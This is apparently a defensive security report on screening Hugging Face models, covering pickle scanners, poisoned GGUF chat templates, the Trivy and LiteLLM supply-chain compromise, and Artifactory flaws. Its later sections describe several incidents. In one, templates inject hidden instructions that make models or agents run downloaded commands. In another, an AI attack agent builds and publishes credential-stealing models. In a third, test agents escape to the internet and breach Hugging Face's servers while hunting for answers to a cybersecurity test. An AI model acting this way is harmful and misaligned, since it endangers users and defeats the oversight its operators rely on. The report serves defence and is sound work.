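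The study's main comparison also overstates the new scanner's advantage. It reports F1 scores, which fall with both missed files and false alarms, of 90% for the new scanner and 63% for Fickling, the best of the existing ones. But the 90% is consistent with the detection figures only if it averages separate scores for malicious and harmless files, while the existing scanners' scores cover malicious files alone. Scored the same way as the existing scanners, the new one gets about 82%. Fickling's percentages are consistent with each other only if they cover at most 154 of the 727 files.

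The figures for ModelScan and PickleScan need even more caution. Ohayon and colleagues counted every issue ModelScan reported, however minor, as an alarm. By that count, ModelScan flagged every harmless file, including those in the PickleBall collection, where Kellas and colleagues had found a false-alarm rate of 6%. The counting rule may explain some of these false alarms, but a file with no issues should still have passed. PickleScan flagged every harmless file in one collection and about 7% in the other. A fault in the test setup seems at least as likely as a real difference between the files.

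The method may still be useful alongside other scanners, because it doesn't depend on knowing the names of dangerous functions. It detected nine files with unusual packaging, most of which the existing scanners failed to read. It also detected five working malicious files, one of which Hugging Face's scanners had missed. An attacker who knew the method might be able to evade it by adding harmless instructions until the shares looked normal.

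The study also found that PickleScan took an average of 0.17 seconds per file, ModelScan 2.8 seconds and ClamAV 11.9 seconds, while the new scanner took less than a millisecond. The 14 seconds listed for PickleBall is misleading because it includes writing the permitted list, which a user does once per library. For most companies, the time people spend on false alarms will matter more than these delays.

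### How many false alarms for each malicious model

Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 models a company brings in is malicious, and that the company uses PyTorch's restricted loader as its gate. With the rates from Pradhan and colleagues, the loader detects 68% of malicious models and rejects 1.8% of harmless ones. For 10,000 models, the expected results are:

- detections: 1 × 0.68 = 0.68
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.018 = about 180

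Only about 1 alarm in 266 would be real. If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each alarm, the reviews would take 60 hours, and the company would still have a one-in-three chance of letting the malicious model in. The reviewer might also check less carefully after a hundred false alarms.

The same calculation for the other tools gives these results:

| Tool | Expected detections | Expected false alarms |
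|---|---|---|
| PickleScan or ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1 | 9,446 |
| Restricted loader | 0.68 | 180 |
| ModelTracer | 0.89 | 0 |

ModelTracer raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless models, but its true false-alarm rate may not be zero. A tool that flags 1 harmless model in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 3,000, and it would raise about 10 false alarms on the roughly 10,000 harmless models here.

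Better detection would barely change the ratio of false alarms to detections. If the restricted loader caught every malicious model, as it did with the 85 real ones, the company would still get 180 false alarms for one detection. The share of models that are malicious matters much more. If it were 1 in 100, the loader would make 68 detections with 178 false alarms, so more than a quarter of the alarms would be real. The vendors' counts for the whole hub differ too much to show which assumed share is closer to the truth. A company that uses only models from well-known publishers probably encounters a smaller share of malicious ones than a company that lets staff download anything.

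Reviewing false alarms may take less work than their number suggests, because many have the same cause. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, the 219 rejected repositories used only 36 different functions that the loader didn't permit. A reviewer could check those 36 functions once, instead of opening 219 models, and permit the ones that can't do harm whatever arguments the file passes to them.

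### The damaged files of 2025 and PickleScan's later fixes

These tests compare particular versions of the scanners, which keep changing as people find ways around them. In January 2025, for example, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not marked unsafe. Each contained code that would connect to an outside server and give the server's operator control of the victim's computer.

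The pickles in these models were damaged. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so it reported an error without flagging any. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the pickle is valid, and in these files the harmful instructions came before the damage. A user who loaded one would have seen an error only after the harmful code had run.

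The models also used a form of compression that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method. It reported them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to look for dangerous functions in damaged files.

Researchers have since reported more flaws in PickleScan, and nearly all belong to two classes. In one, the scanner can't read a file, or reads it differently from the program that loads it. In the other, the file uses a dangerous function that the scanner's list doesn't cover. Sonatype reported four flaws, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more. Advisories from GitLab and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* cover later ones:

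| Source | Class of flaw | PickleScan version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | Both | 0.0.23 |
| JFrog | Both | 0.0.31 |
| GitLab | Unreadable or misread files | 1.0.3 |
| OSV | Unlisted functions | 1.0.4 |

On 29 June 2025, JFrog reported the three flaws it had found, and the fixed version came out on 2 September. Even users with the latest version were exposed for those nine weeks. The tests above used versions 0.0.30 and 0.0.32, so they don't measure the current scanner.

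Blocking any model whose scan ends in an error protects a company against many unreadable files, even before a fix is available. JFrog recommends this, and the pipeline described earlier does it. This rule would have stopped the two models that ReversingLabs found, but it doesn't help when a scanner misreads a file and reports it clean.

Unlisted functions are harder to deal with, because the scan finishes normally. The OSV advisory suggests treating unknown functions as dangerous or switching to a permitted list. JFrog prefers a forbidden list that a research team keeps up to date, arguing that strict permitted lists delay work and encourage developers to turn off the check. JFrog sells a scanner of that kind, but Fickling's 2,834 false alarms give its argument some support. The repeated fixes to PickleScan support the advisory's position.

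Cisco, which also makes scanning tools, reports that many of the issues people file against pickle scanners concern ways to evade them, and that testing for these is hard. A company that relies on a scanner should keep a small set of harmless and deliberately suspicious test files, and scan them after each update. The harmless files should include models its own teams use, because the false alarm rate depends heavily on which models are scanned.

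### Combining scanners or refusing pickle

A company could run several scanners and block a model if any of them flags it. This helps only if the scanners miss different malicious files. PickleScan and ModelScan together would still have caught none of the 3,000 files built to evade them, because both rely on lists of forbidden imports.

The restricted loader and ModelTracer are a better pair. Together they would have caught between 2,821 and 2,860 of those files, or about 95%, with 54 false alarms. The loader blocks functions that haven't been approved, and ModelTracer can detect harmful behaviour from an approved function. But both tools load the model, so the company would need to run every check on an isolated machine.

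Combining scanners does not help where they all have the same gap. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues identified 22 ways in which five AI frameworks load pickle data, and all the scanners they tested missed 19 of them.

The alternative to scanning pickle files is to refuse them all, which removes the need to decide whether a particular file is dangerous. Trail of Bits, which makes a pickle scanner, still recommends avoiding pickle, and JFrog advises organisations to use only safe formats such as safetensors.

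How much a company loses by refusing pickle files depends on whether the models it wants exist in another format. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. Repositories that also offered safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion of these, so a company could use safetensors instead for roughly four-fifths of the downloads. However, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

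Counts of new uploads overstate the need for pickle. Ohayon and colleagues report that publishers uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face in two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of those pickles only record training settings. Kellas and colleagues found such files beside adapted versions of recent language models, which can run without them.

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw that it could ban pickle, do nothing, or make pickle as safe as possible, and it chose the last. A ban would cut off every model on the hub that is available only as pickle. A ban is much more practical for a company, which only has to replace the pickle models it uses.

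If a model comes only as pickle, the company can often convert it. Someone has to load the file once to do this, preferably on an isolated machine that they can wipe. For a file that contains a simple dictionary of weights, this script is enough:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("pytorch_model.bin", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
save_file({name: w.clone().contiguous() for name, w in weights.items()},
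          "model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})
```

Setting `weights_only=True` turns on the restricted loader. The machine should have PyTorch and safetensors installed from the company's own sources, and no other software that the model's publisher recommends. The files that Pradhan and colleagues built should then be harmless, because they depend on outside code that isn't installed.

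After the conversion, the company should check that the old and new files produce the same outputs for a few inputs. It should then delete the pickle, and scan and approve the new file like any other. The publisher's signature won't cover a converted model.

Models that publishers saved as complete Python objects are harder to convert, because safetensors can hold the weights but not the objects around them. Many of the models that the restricted loader rejects, including the YOLO ones, are probably of this kind. A team that needs such a model can ask the publisher for a version with the weights stored separately, or rebuild the model from the library's own code and copy the weights into it. If neither is possible, the team can request an exception for that exact file and run the model on a machine with no credentials and no internet access.

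## Three malicious uploads of 2026 and which checks would have caught them

Only one of three malicious campaigns that appeared on Hugging Face in 2026 used pickle files, and it could also get in without them. The attackers put their code in an ordinary script, in the Python files that load with a model, and behind the weights of GGUF files. Refusing pickle files closes off one way for a model to run code, but it would not have been enough to stop any of the three campaigns.

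### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found a malicious copy at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, then one of the most popular models on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The one difference was that it told users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

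The script began with decoy code that printed fake training results. It then called a function, named as if it checked for damaged files, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. After several more downloads, the victim's computer ran a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack worked only on Windows, because on Linux and macOS the command failed and the script hid the error.

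HiddenLayer published a first warning that afternoon, while the copy was still trending, and reported the copy to Hugging Face, which soon removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same script and the same address for its commands, so the operation had been on the hub for at least 13 days before HiddenLayer exposed it. Fadilpašić reported in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that linked repositories were also taken down. The April and May scripts have different hashes, so checking for the April script's hash would not have caught the May script.

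The attack affected people who followed the instructions on the page, and it did not depend on how the model loaded. A developer who used `from_pretrained` would probably never have downloaded `loader.py`, because the library requests only the files it needs. Neither a pickle scanner nor a dynamic scanner that loads only the model would have detected the attack.

The intake pipeline described earlier fetches the complete repository, so it would have stored the script with the model unless a scanner flagged it. Bandit would probably have flagged `loader.py`, which disabled certificate verification and then ran what it downloaded. An allowlist of file types is an even simpler check, since no model needs a `.bat` file to load.

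### Can anyone trust the 244,000 downloads?

The copy showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, which put it at the top of the hub's trending list. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the copy, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and ten fitted neither pattern.

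The evidence about downloads is indirect, but the count is very easy to fake. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every request for certain files, even HEAD requests, which download nothing. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that repeat downloads by the same user count separately. One laptop could send the requests needed to reach 244,000 in 18 hours, which is about four a second.

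The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were. Even a genuine download did no harm unless the user then ran the script on Windows. Hugging Face could make a better estimate from its logs, which record an anonymised user or network address for each request, but outsiders see only the public counter. A user also reported that the counter's totals fell from one day to the next, in a July 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum titled *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

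A company should not use popularity as a condition for approval. A rule that admitted any model with more than 100,000 downloads would have admitted this one within a day.

### Models that an AI agent published

On 24 November, a new account published a model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. JFrog described the incident in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup summarises. The model's configuration file pointed Transformers to Python files in the repository, including `modeling_evil.py`. If a user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, this code ran before the library read any weights.

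The publisher had also put the same code in two pickle files and written a chat template designed to escape Jinja's restrictions. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks those pickles, and Transformers restricts what a template can do. Some model servers use Jinja without the restrictions, so the template could have worked there.

The code collected environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and keys, and looked for a Kubernetes access token. It then uploaded what it found as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. This made the theft hard to spot in network logs, because a company that downloads models already allows traffic to the site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers read from Hugging Face but blocking requests that write to it.

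The attacker was the first known victim. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had produced it and published that machine's secrets. The leak exposed ARTEX, an AI attack agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, along with its API key, database password and task list. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent itself had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

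The account next published nine malformed repositories to test how software loads a tokenizer. Five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance` under a new account name. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day: the two models, the nine tests and two repositories for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that data from a real victim had reached them.

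Without the weights, a pickle scanner would have had nothing to read. The scanners that Siddiq and colleagues tried had also reported nothing in code that runs when a model loads.

The loading test in the intake pipeline would have stopped the second model because the repository contained no weights. The test also leaves `trust_remote_code` off, so the attacker's code would not have run. A developer with the setting on would have seen an error too, but only after the code had sent off the passwords. A rule that rejects repositories without weights is worth having, though an attacker can defeat it by adding a harmless safetensors file.

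Pinning a revision, which ThreatRoundup also advises, would not have helped here because both models were malicious in their first version. Blocking the account by name would not have helped much either, since the account changed its name between the two uploads, though its internal account number stayed the same.

### Five GGUF models from two accounts

The third campaign is really two, which Düzgün reported together in November for the security project Malspark. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) supply the dates:

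| November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | The account `timdedid` published three identical copies of a small Qwen model |
| 22 and 24 | A new account, `Mir2k`, uploaded two models with a hidden program and clean chat templates |
| 26 | `Mir2k` replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart, and Malspark scanned the hub |
| 27 | Malspark published its report while all five models were still online |
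| 28 | Hugging Face had disabled all five |
| 29 | A copy of the `timdedid` model was still available from Ollama, which has its own public library of models |

Both accounts offered "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Each `Mir2k` file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after its weights. Programs such as llama.cpp never read that part of the file, so the model worked normally. The later template added a message, hidden from the user, that told the model to begin every answer with a particular command. Pasting that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program.

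The `timdedid` template targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. This worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out. Malspark could not recover the script, so what it did is not publicly known.

Düzgün found that both attackers used only a template's normal ability to write the text that the model reads. Jinja's restrictions keep a template from reaching the rest of the computer, but they don't prevent this. Promptfoo notes that poisoned templates pass the hub's malware checks because they are valid template code. Pillar Security described the attack in July 2025 and warned that the hub's page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. A reviewer should therefore read the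 template in the downloaded file.

The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan, 2,428 a day later and 2,807 on 28 November. Malspark claimed more than 2,400 "victims" in its report's headline, although it explains in the text that downloads are not people. The hub counts every GGUF file separately, so one person who copies a whole repository can add several downloads. Malspark's own requests probably added a few. Anyone who downloaded a `Mir2k` model before 26 November received the program without the command that starts it. The number of infected computers is unknown.

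### How Malspark searched 2.56 petabytes

According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), Malspark fetched only the start and end of each GGUF file, using range requests, which ask a web server for part of a file. The start contains the chat template and the positions of the weights, and the end shows whether anything follows the weights.

The hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights, which would take about 237 days to download over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Malspark examined 572,184 templates without running any. If it fetched 10 MB for each, which is only a guess at the size, the total would be 5.7 terabytes and take less than 13 hours at the same speed. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, describes an earlier survey of GGUF templates by Hugging Face that used the same shortcut.

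The figure of 3,273,389 covers all public model repositories, but only about 7% of them contained GGUF files, so the search for data after the weights applied to a much smaller group. Reading only the two ends of a file would also miss data hidden among the weights.

Malspark reported on its own tool, gguf-radar, which it released with the findings and recommends as a remedy. Malspark removed security tests and research samples by hand to reach its count of five models, so that count doesn't show how many harmless models the tool flagged. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation. *Canary*, an anonymous, undated project page, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. Some of those may have disappeared before November, or *Canary* may have counted research samples that Malspark left out.

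Others have confirmed parts of the report. Faisal writes that Hugging Face disabled the five repositories for breaking its content policy. KIberblick found that the hash of the copy on Ollama matched the one Malspark published for the malicious file. The description of what the hidden program does still depends on Malspark's analysis.

### Why a scan on first download could pass

If a company had downloaded a `Mir2k` model on 25 November and scanned it once, a pickle scanner would have found no pickle, and a template scanner would have found a clean template because the attacker had not yet changed it.

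Antivirus software might also have missed these models. The first contained an ordinary Windows program followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that looked only at the last few kilobytes would have seen only filler. In the second, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. KIberblick adds that the hub's own virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of the two models has nine billion parameters, which take up at least 4.5 GB at four bits per weight, so the hub probably never scanned it for viruses. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

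What happened next would have depended on which revision the company used:

| Revision in use | Hidden program | Chat template | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned before the change | Present | Clean | The program stays inactive |
| `main`, downloaded before the change and again after it | Present | Malicious after the second download | The user starts to see the command |
| Pinned after the change | Present | Malicious | The user sees the command until somebody replaces the model |

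Pinning an early revision would have helped even before anyone knew about the attack, but another program or a pasted command could still have started the trojan.

Pinning was even less useful against the other uploads. The `timdedid` models seem to have been malicious from the start, like the agent's. In the May attack, the commands were on a text-sharing site, so the attacker could replace them without changing the repository's commit hash or any file hash.

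### Surplus bytes in GGUF and safetensors

One kind of first scan would have caught the `Mir2k` models: a comparison of the file's real length with the length it should have. A GGUF header gives the position and size of each block of weights. The data should end at:

expected end = start of the weights + the largest value of (position + size) for any block

Suppose the weights start at byte 4,096, and the last block begins 1,000,000 bytes later and takes up 65,536 bytes. The data should end at byte 1,069,632. If the file is 12,539,632 bytes long, the model doesn't use the last 11.47 MB.

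Programs that run GGUF files don't make this comparison. They read the weights at the positions given in the header and ignore everything else. The safetensors loader does, and it rejects a file unless its blocks of weights fill the data section exactly. The two-by-two block described near the beginning needs 8 bytes of data. With a 56-byte header and the 8 bytes that give the header's length, the file must be 72 bytes long, and it fails to load if someone adds one byte.

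This would have ruled out the `Mir2k` method of hiding a program, but not its template. Düzgün points out that safetensors models have the same kind of template in a separate file. Safetensors also can't prevent somebody from hiding data in the weights, as researchers did in 2021 by changing the least significant bits of each number. The altered weights still load as valid numbers, and another program would have to extract the data.

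A company that needs GGUF can make the comparison itself. This script uses `gguf`, the llama.cpp project's Python package, and reads the file without running the model:

```python
import sys
from hashlib import sha256
from pathlib import Path
from gguf import GGUFReader

path = Path(sys.argv[1])
approved = set(Path("approved-templates.txt").read_text().split())
model = GGUFReader(path)

end = max(int(t.data_offset) + int(t.n_bytes) for t in model.tensors)
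if path.stat().st_size - end >= 32:
    sys.exit("Unexplained data after the weights")

for key, field in model.fields.items():
    if key.split(".")[:2] == ["tokenizer", "chat_template"]:
        if sha256(field.contents().encode()).hexdigest() not in approved:
            sys.exit("Somebody needs to read this template")
```

The first test allows up to 31 extra bytes because programs that write GGUF files normally round the length up to a multiple of 32. It should have stopped both `Mir2k` models on the day they appeared. The second test compares each template's hash with a list the company has approved. It loops over the templates because, as NobodyWho notes, a model can have several. It should have stopped the `timdedid` models and the changed `Mir2k` ones.

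The script doesn't check every place an attacker can hide data. Malspark showed in the laboratory that an attacker can also enlarge the gap between the header and the weights, or put data in blocks of weights that the model treats as zeros. A scanner can easily check the size of the gap, but it has to read the whole file to find data in the blocks.

### Templates that change after approval

Any change to the template inside a GGUF file changes the file's hash, so the intake pipeline would have treated the changed `Mir2k` models as new and checked them again. A proxy that serves `main` should hold each new commit until a scan has finished. In both cases, the new scan can detect a malicious template only if the scanner reads templates.

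On its own, a changed template is weak evidence of an attack. According to the PyPI page for a program that tests templates, people who publish converted models often edit the templates, for instance to work around a software fault or to let the model use tools. A reviewer should compare the old and new versions and look for text that the template adds to the conversation, especially text that it adds only after certain words appear.

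The number of templates to review may be manageable. In January 2026, Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 compressed models on the hub, about 2,600 of them with distinct chat templates. If most of the others reuse familiar templates, a scanner could clear them automatically using a list of approved hashes.

A company can also ignore the template in the file. Local Model Watch notes that llama.cpp accepts a separate template through the `--chat-template-file` option, and that Ollama has a similar setting. With a reviewed template from the model's original developer, neither `Mir2k`'s command nor `timdedid`'s fake instruction would have reached the model, though the hidden program would still have been in the file.

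### Seven checks against the three campaigns

A list of approved publishers would have stopped all three malicious uploads. For example, a list that included `openai` would have admitted the real Privacy Filter and refused the copy from `Open-OSS`. This is partly luck, because the attackers all used unknown accounts instead of taking over trusted ones. The list would also inconvenience GGUF users, who often depend on conversions by people they don't know.

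A signature check would have worked only if the company refused any model not signed by a publisher it had named in advance. That rule would also have blocked the real Privacy Filter unless OpenAI had signed it.

A catalogue lookup with a strict policy would have refused the uploads until the vendor had analysed them. After that, the result would have depended on whether the vendor's scanners read scripts, Python files and templates.

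Waiting may be the easiest defence. JFrog's 14-day age rule would have stopped all the November models and the copied Privacy Filter, because Hugging Face removed each of them within about a week. It would also have held back the changed `Mir2k` templates, because they counted as new versions. The six repositories from April were 13 days old when HiddenLayer exposed the operation, one day short of the limit.

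In the table below, an asterisk marks a result that somebody observed. Everything else is an inference from how the check works.

| Check | Copied OpenAI model, May | AI agent's two models, November | Five GGUF models, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle scan | Misses the script | Could catch the first; the hub gave no warning for the second* | Missed the two with the hidden program*; would miss the other three |
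| Whole-repository scan | Catches it if the scanner reads scripts | Catches both if the scanner reads Python files | Catches all five if the scanner measures GGUF files and reads templates |
| Catalogue lookup | Blocks it until analysed, if the policy refuses unlisted models; then depends on the vendor | Same | Same, and the vendor must check again after the template changes |
| Publisher allowlist | Blocks it | Blocks both | Blocks all five |
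| Signature check | Blocks it if the company requires a named signer | Same | Same |
| Pinned revision | No protection, and the malware can change without a new commit | No protection | Keeps out the changed `Mir2k` templates if pinned earlier, but not the hidden program; no protection from `timdedid` |
| Rescan on change | No help, since the repository need not change | No help, since both were malicious from the start | Catches the changed `Mir2k` templates if the scanner reads them |

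## Attacks on the scanner, the proxy and the hub

All of these checks run on software that attackers can target directly. In March 2026 attackers used a popular scanner to steal passwords from the pipelines that ran it, and in July intruders got into Hugging Face's servers.

### How an attack on Trivy reached LiteLLM

Trivy is Aqua Security's free scanner for known software vulnerabilities. It runs in pipelines the same way a model scanner does, though it doesn't scan models. Many teams use it through `trivy-action`, a ready-made GitHub step that they refer to by version tag. Anyone with enough access can move such a tag to a different commit, as on Hugging Face.

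Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers used a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline to steal a privileged access token |
| 1 March | The Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but missed some |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action` to malicious code, and all seven tags of a related action, `setup-trivy` |
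| 19 March, 18:22 | A malicious release of the Trivy program, 0.69.4, became available |
| 19 March, 20:38 | The Trivy team identified the attack and started removing the malicious files |
| 20 March, 05:40 | The exposure of `trivy-action` users ended |
| 22 March | The attackers, who had regained access, published two more malicious versions as Docker images |

The malicious action collected the pipeline's secrets, such as cloud passwords and publishing tokens, and then ran the real scan, so the job finished with its usual results. It sent the secrets to a server whose address was a misspelling of Aqua's. If that failed and the job had a suitable GitHub token, the action uploaded the secrets to a new public repository in the victim's account.

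A user would have noticed little. The pipeline still named the same version as the day before, and the attackers had copied the author, date and description of each original commit. GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags.

One of the pipelines that ran Trivy belonged to LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call language models from many companies. On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the first at 10:39 and the second soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Both versions searched the user's machine for passwords and keys. The attackers seem to have uploaded them straight to PyPI, so anyone who read LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

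Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three features of LiteLLM's pipeline: it didn't pin the version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. LiteLLM describes the link to Trivy as its current understanding. The dates and the kind of secret the Trivy malware collected are consistent with that link, but LiteLLM hasn't identified the run that leaked the passwords in either of its statements.

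### What would have protected a scan job

LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub's system, so it probably received the malicious Trivy program rather than the GitHub action. This affects which precautions would have worked. The results below are inferences from the two companies' accounts:

| Precaution | Teams using `trivy-action` by tag | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to the action by commit hash | Keeps the old, clean code | Probably no effect, but fixing the version of Trivy would have worked |
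| Give the job no deployment secrets | The malware runs but finds much less | Keeps the publishing passwords safe if the scan also runs separately |
| Restrict outgoing traffic | Blocks the misspelled address, but not an upload to GitHub if the job may contact GitHub | Same |
| Run the scan apart from the build | Protects the secrets and files of other steps | Keeps the publishing passwords safe |

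Aqua Security recommends the full commit hash as the only reliable protection against moved tags. The intake pipeline shown earlier needs this correction too, because it refers to two of GitHub's own actions as `@v4` and `@v3`, which are tags. The first should read:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@<40-character commit hash>   # v4
```

A hash pins only the action's own files. If the action downloads a scanner when it runs, the team has to pin the scanner's version too, preferably with a checksum. Someone who updated the hash on the evening of 19 March could also have copied the hash of a malicious commit. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of the packages in their pipeline. Version 0.69.4 of Trivy was available for less than three and a half hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided it. A scanner one day out of date will rarely miss anything the new version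 detects.

Keeping publishing credentials away from the scanner would have helped LiteLLM most. The malicious program would still have run, but the attackers would have needed another way to publish a release. Dholakia and Jaff are also moving to publishing credentials that expire quickly. These would probably have expired by 24 March, up to five days after the theft, but an attacker who acts within minutes can still use them.

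A compromised scanner can steal secrets even if they are left out of the scan step. On GitHub's own machines, the Trivy malware read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the job, which holds the secrets for every step. On a company's own build servers, it searched more than 50 places where people keep keys and passwords. It also requested the machine's credentials from the cloud provider's internal service, so it could obtain credentials even from a server with no stored passwords.

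The intake pipeline has this weakness. Its scan step receives no secrets, but it runs in the same job as the step that uploads approved models. A malicious scanner might steal that step's password or change the model before the upload. Running the scanner in a container, as the loading test already does, removes most of this access:

```yaml
      - name: Scan
        run: |
          mkdir -m 777 out
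          docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
            --cap-drop ALL --user 65534 -e HOME=/tmp \
            -v "$PWD/model:/model:ro" -v "$PWD/out:/out" \
            registry.example.com/model-scan@sha256:<64-character hash> \
            modelaudit scan /model --strict --no-cache --timeout 1800 \
            --format sarif --output /out/scan.sarif
```

The scanner writes its report to `out`, and the next step must read it from there. The hash after `sha256:` pins the exact container image, which the company builds itself. Using a separate machine that the company wipes after each scan would be safer still, but the company would have to copy the model to it.

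Some commercial scanners can't work without their vendor's servers. For those, the company can allow traffic only to the vendor's address and supply a credential that can only submit scans. This is less secure than blocking all network access, because a compromised vendor could receive whatever the scanner reads.

None of these precautions stops a compromised scanner from reporting that a malicious model is clean. The Trivy malware did not change the scan results, but another attacker might. Including a test file that should always trigger an alert in each scan would expose a scanner that reports every file as clean. A scanner that ignores only the attacker's model is harder to detect, and the best protection is probably a second scanner from another supplier. Both scanners could still be compromised, since Aqua Security reports that the security firm Wiz found a parallel compromise of the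 GitHub action for another scanner, KICS.

A team that has run a compromised scanner should replace every secret the job could reach, as Aqua Security advises. It is easy to miss one, as Aqua itself did when attackers got back in using credentials left over from 1 March. If the scan job had no secrets, there is little to replace.

### Flaws in Artifactory

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that AI agents under test had reached the internet through flaws in its self-hosted copy of Artifactory. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI reported the flaws and that a fix was available by 27 July. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, but companies that run Artifactory themselves had to upgrade.

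JFrog published 13 advisories that day, eight of them rated high, without stating which flaws the agents had used. It added 30 more by 28 August. The last was critical and, in the default configuration, could let anyone with network access to the server become an administrator without an account.

Versions of Artifactory before these are affected:

| Release line | Fixes most of the July flaws | Fixes the critical August flaw |
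|---|---|---|
| 7.111 | 7.111.18 | 7.111.21 |
| 7.117 | 7.117.25 | 7.117.28 |
| 7.125 | 7.125.18 | 7.125.20 |
| 7.133 | 7.133.27 | 7.133.29 |
| 7.146 | 7.146.34 | 7.146.38 |
| 7.161 | 7.161.15 | 7.161.20 |

Attackers appear to be using the critical flaw, so fixing it is urgent. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites public reports of attacks and notes that the American cyber security agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. JFrog offers a configuration change for companies that can't upgrade quickly.

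Upgrading within an old release line may not be enough. On 12 August, JFrog disclosed a flaw that let a user with few privileges tamper with cached package information, so that Artifactory might deliver untrusted content. The advisory lists every version before 7.146.28 as affected, including 7.133.29. Several other August flaws are fixed only in the 7.146 and 7.161 lines. A company should therefore move to at least 7.146.38 or 7.161.20.

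A related flaw in early 7.161 versions let an attacker with no account put untrusted content in the cache. JFrog doesn't state whether either caching flaw affects Hugging Face repositories. If either does, a developer could request a pinned revision and receive different files.

The hash comparison at deployment would catch a model that somebody altered inside Artifactory after approval, because the expected hash is stored in the service's deployment settings rather than in Artifactory. It wouldn't catch a change made before the intake pipeline fetched the model. To catch that, the company would have to compare the files with the hashes on the hub or check a publisher's signature.

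An attacker who becomes an administrator can also switch off Curation or approve a model, so the company should limit which machines can reach the server. It should also limit the server's internet access to the sources it needs. Servers on disconnected networks need the upgrade too, because an attacker needs only to reach the server from inside the network to exploit the critical flaw.

### The breach of Hugging Face

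In the same month, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on the servers that process uploads. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the intrusion while searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

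Hugging Face reported that its investigation of the intrusion found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (the demonstration programs it hosts). It also said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The second statement is stronger because it describes a check and its result, not just an absence of evidence.

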